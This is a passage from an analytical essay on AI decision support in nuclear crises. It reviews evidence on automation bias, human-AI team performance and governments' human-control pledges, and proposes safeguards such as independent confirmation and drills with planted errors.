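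The sample is even smaller because governments classify many of the records, and because the people involved sometimes did not realise that anything dangerous was happening. Miles points out that so few nuclear cases are known that reinterpreting one can change the whole picture. If Miles is right about Able Archer, one of the most famous near misses was not a near miss.

The nuclear record is also biased because every alarm in it was false. Petrov was right to doubt the screen, but an officer who ignored every warning without looking would also have been right every time. The record therefore cannot be used to judge how well either officer would have recognised a real attack. It also cannot include a false alarm that led to a full nuclear war, since few people would have survived to study it.

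The most useful figures here may be the counts of 3,703 routine conferences and 147 more serious ones. These were alarms that came to nothing, and counting them makes it possible to estimate how often the system and its staff went wrong. Governments that use AI for warning could keep a similar log of every estimate, what people did about it and what happened afterwards, including the cases where nothing happened.

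## How people use machine advice, and what human control requires

The fifth and last claim in the case for the machine is that people can use its output well. The Patriot crews trusted their machine when it was wrong. The crew of the Vincennes made the opposite mistake and did not believe correct information from theirs. A few disasters can't show which mistake is more common, so researchers have given people machine advice, made some of it wrong on purpose, and counted how often people followed it.

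### Following wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary. They then usually received advice, some of it wrong, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in training.

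People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

However, these rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, little better than chance, so many had good reason to listen to an adviser. The results therefore show who relies on AI more, but not whether they rely on it too much.

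In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked at errors directly. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

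| | West Point cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where it was wrong (estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets made this mistake less than half as often as the public, but the reason is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education, but they didn't test this. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, and ChatGPT came out in between. Neither knowledge of AI nor skill in the practice rounds significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice.

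The study also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it. In about 45% of rounds, participants in both groups received correct AI advice and did not change their answer. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice.

That figure probably overstates the problem. The count for cadets covers 516 rounds, close to the roughly 524 easier rounds in which an AI would have advised them (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). It therefore seems to include rounds where the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The study is much better evidence of how people respond to wrong advice than of how often they reject good advice.

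### Soldiers who discounted the machine

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract in Schneier on Security, *AI for Military Support*, 2026) that used a replica of a real AI system for recommending military targets. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the machine, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

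Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. But they compared how willing people were to approve strikes, which doesn't show how often those people would catch a wrong target. Someone can prefer a human source to a machine and still approve bad targets from both. Giving people more detail is an improvement only if it helps them tell good recommendations from bad ones.

An Australian experiment found that soldiers may ignore a machine altogether. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops and had them decide whether to shoot. In some films, objects on the screen were labelled as an AI system would label them, and some of the labels were wrong.

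The labels made no significant difference, whether right or wrong. In one set of films, participants made more mistakes when the stranger carried a camera instead of a rifle, and correct labels did not measurably help. Dobos and colleagues had warned participants that the labels could be wrong, so they may have relied on what they saw instead.

The leader can't check the program's 29% against the rival's intentions, because nobody can see those intentions. The nearest equivalent in the aircraft test is the harder rounds, where an important feature was completely hidden. Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their error rates because participants had no way to check the advice.

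### What people say about trusting AI

Survey results differ from the results of these tests. In the nine countries Horowitz and Kahn studied, 46% of people agreed that AI was on balance more accurate than humans, while 43% called it dangerous. More West Point cadets disagreed than agreed that AI was more accurate, by 7 percentage points. In the young public sample, more people agreed than disagreed, by 27 points. The cadets were nevertheless more enthusiastic about AI's possible benefits. Kahn and colleagues also cite surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which military respondents trusted AI in theory but were cautious about how to use and supervise it.

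In the West Point comparison, participants with a more favourable view of AI were not significantly more likely to follow its wrong advice. The leader would therefore learn little by asking the aides whether they trust the program. Knowing how often they had caught its mistakes in exercises would be more useful.

An organisation can also make its staff rely on a machine, whatever they think of it. The Patriot crews, for example, followed their training. Kahn and colleagues note that if commanders write standing procedures instructing staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the commanders.

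### When a person and a machine do worse together

Keeping a person involved is supposed to combine the strengths of human and machine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this idea by pooling 106 experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis with 420 newer papers, all on generative AI. The table gives the differences in standard deviations so that results from different tests can be compared.

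| Comparison | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of +0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. But a person and an AI together usually do worse than the better of the two would do alone.

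The 2024 results differed greatly depending on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that when the person was better, the pair outperformed the person by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the pair underperformed the AI by 0.54.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an adviser answers 65% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 questions, we would expect:

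- both to be right on 52
- only the program to be right on 28
- only the adviser to be right on 13
- both to be wrong on 7

The adviser and the program disagree on 41 questions. If the adviser settles those by tossing a coin, the pair gets 72 or 73 right, more than the adviser alone but fewer than the program. To beat the program, the adviser has to settle more than 28 of the 41 correctly, which requires some idea of when the program is likely to be wrong.

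If the adviser is wrong every time the program is, the pair can't do better than the program's own 80%, and they reach that only if the adviser defers to the program whenever they disagree. Someone who has read the same reports as the program may therefore add less than someone who knows one fact it lacks, such as the date of the rival's annual exercise.

AI forecasters would probably be more accurate than the leader's advisers on ordinary political questions, but that isn't enough reason to let the program decide alone. Without scored forecasts from past crises with this rival, nobody knows whether the program or the advisers would be more useful to the leader in this one.

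The 2026 results also suggest that pairs do better when the person and the AI handle different parts of a task. In the scenario, the program could search the files and do the arithmetic while the advisers investigate the exercise and the leader decides how bad each mistake would be. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that patterns like this don't prove cause and effect. Only 171 of their 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

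### What governments have promised

Governments have mostly responded to worries about AI and nuclear weapons by promising that people will control the final decision on any use of these weapons. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states that have said this in some form: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea. India repeated the principle at the United Nations on October 19, 2026, as News India Times reported in *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

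In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this was a political statement that did not provide for inspections or define human control. The US defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year is slightly more specific. It says that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

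The UN General Assembly went further on December 1, 2025. Its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, including the parts that use AI. The NPT Briefing Book's *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026) records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026).

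The United States was among the opponents and also voted against a more general resolution on military AI, which passed 167 to 5. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation feared a first step towards centralised global control of the technology.

States without nuclear weapons have continued to press for human control of them. ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), a Telugu-language news report from December 5, describes the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, where 75 states issued a declaration that called for full human control and warned about AI in command systems. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

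### What human control secures

A president could keep the promise that a person will make any decision to use nuclear weapons and still start a war because of a machine's mistake. Suppose a warning program wrongly reports a 98% chance that an attack is under way. The president believes it, decides that 98% is enough and orders a strike.

Militaries already use AI to prepare information for such decisions. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, called AI integral to its analysis of large amounts of data. Daryl Kimball quotes the remark in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech for the Arms Control Association. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that bad data or a compromised model can lead to a wrong use of force even when a person is formally in control.

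Human control still offers some protection. Suppose a machine raises 100 false alarms. A system that launches automatically would act on all of them. People who accepted wrong advice as often as the cadets did would act on about 8, and people who accepted it as often as the young members of the public did would act on about 18. These rates come from a test with pictures of aircraft, so they can't be used to estimate how often a president would believe a false nuclear alarm. A person makes the system safer only by catching the machine's errors, and the cadets could do that because they could see the pictures for themselves.

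A leader who sees only the program's number and its summary has nothing to compare them with. The share of false alarms that get through could then be far higher than 18% and would depend mostly on how believable the machine's output was.

The promises also cover only nuclear weapons. Tonight the leader is deciding whether to order an alert, which may frighten the rival into attacking. A government could let a program make that choice without breaking its promise, even if the crisis later became nuclear.

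Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments need to turn the broad principle into practical safeguards. One such safeguard would be a rule that no leader may act on a machine's warning until someone confirms it from a source the machine did not use. Inspectors would find it hard to check whether a rival followed this rule, but a government would benefit from following it anyway.

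### Making the human check work

People need time to check a machine's output, but there is little direct evidence on how much. Participants in the nine-country experiment changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had shorter deadlines, but the aircraft were also harder to see, so time pressure may not have been the cause.

The volume of output also affects how carefully people can check it. Shereshevsky gives the example of staff who once found 100 targets in a year and now receive 50 a day from AI. CIGI's *AI at War* cites a report that Israeli officers often took less than 20 seconds to approve targets from a system called Lavender, which had a reported error rate of 10%. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such quick decisions were probably wrong. The leader has eight hours to check one estimate, so time is a smaller problem than finding something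 to check it against.

**Independent evidence** is the best-supported remedy. A recent review of research on automation bias, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs get users to question the output and verify it independently. Petrov and the American officers recognised false nuclear alarms in much the same way.

AI could do some of this checking. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests that it could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or recognise that a sensor is faulty. But if the second program uses the same satellite data as the first, a fault in the satellite could mislead both. Agahi also points out that even a real launch may not be a threat, and that an AI may lack the political context needed to judge whether it is.

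The leader should also ask the advisers to write down their own estimates before they see the program's. Participants in the aircraft tests always answered first, which may have made them less likely to accept bad advice. Kahn and colleagues did not test the opposite order, so people who see the machine's answer first may make more errors than the tests found. If three advisers see the program's 29% and then all say "about 30%", the leader may also mistake one source for four that agree.

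Telling people how reliable a machine is can help if the information is true. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5%) as when it described the adviser as still in training (4.6%). Young members of the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The cadets' response was sensible, but it couldn't improve their answers because the researchers had decided at random whether the advice would be right.

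The program's score on ordinary political questions could mislead the leader in a similar way. Showing both estimates, 29% and 2%, would be more useful.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it explained its answers. But *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations did not reliably improve results when the person and the AI were equally accurate. If explanations mainly persuade people to follow the machine, they will help when it is right but do harm when it is wrong. A list of the reports behind the 29% would be safer than a fluent argument for it, because the advisers could check the reports and notice what was missing.

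Defense One's headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers didn't train anyone and then measure the change. In the article, Horowitz says more cautiously that training could be effective, and that the cadets' education is probably not typical of the US military. A short course might even backfire if people with a little knowledge of AI do rely on it most.

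Practice at catching errors may work better than lessons about AI. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People who use a very accurate program get little practice at catching errors. If the program makes a serious mistake in one briefing out of 200, an aide who reads one briefing a week will see a serious mistake about once every four years.

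A government could plant errors in staff drills, for instance by hiding the note about the rival's annual exercise, and record how often the staff noticed. The leader would then have a measure of how often the people advising on the program's output miss such errors. The drills would have to run on separate computers, because the American false alarm of November 1979 began when test data got into the live warning system.
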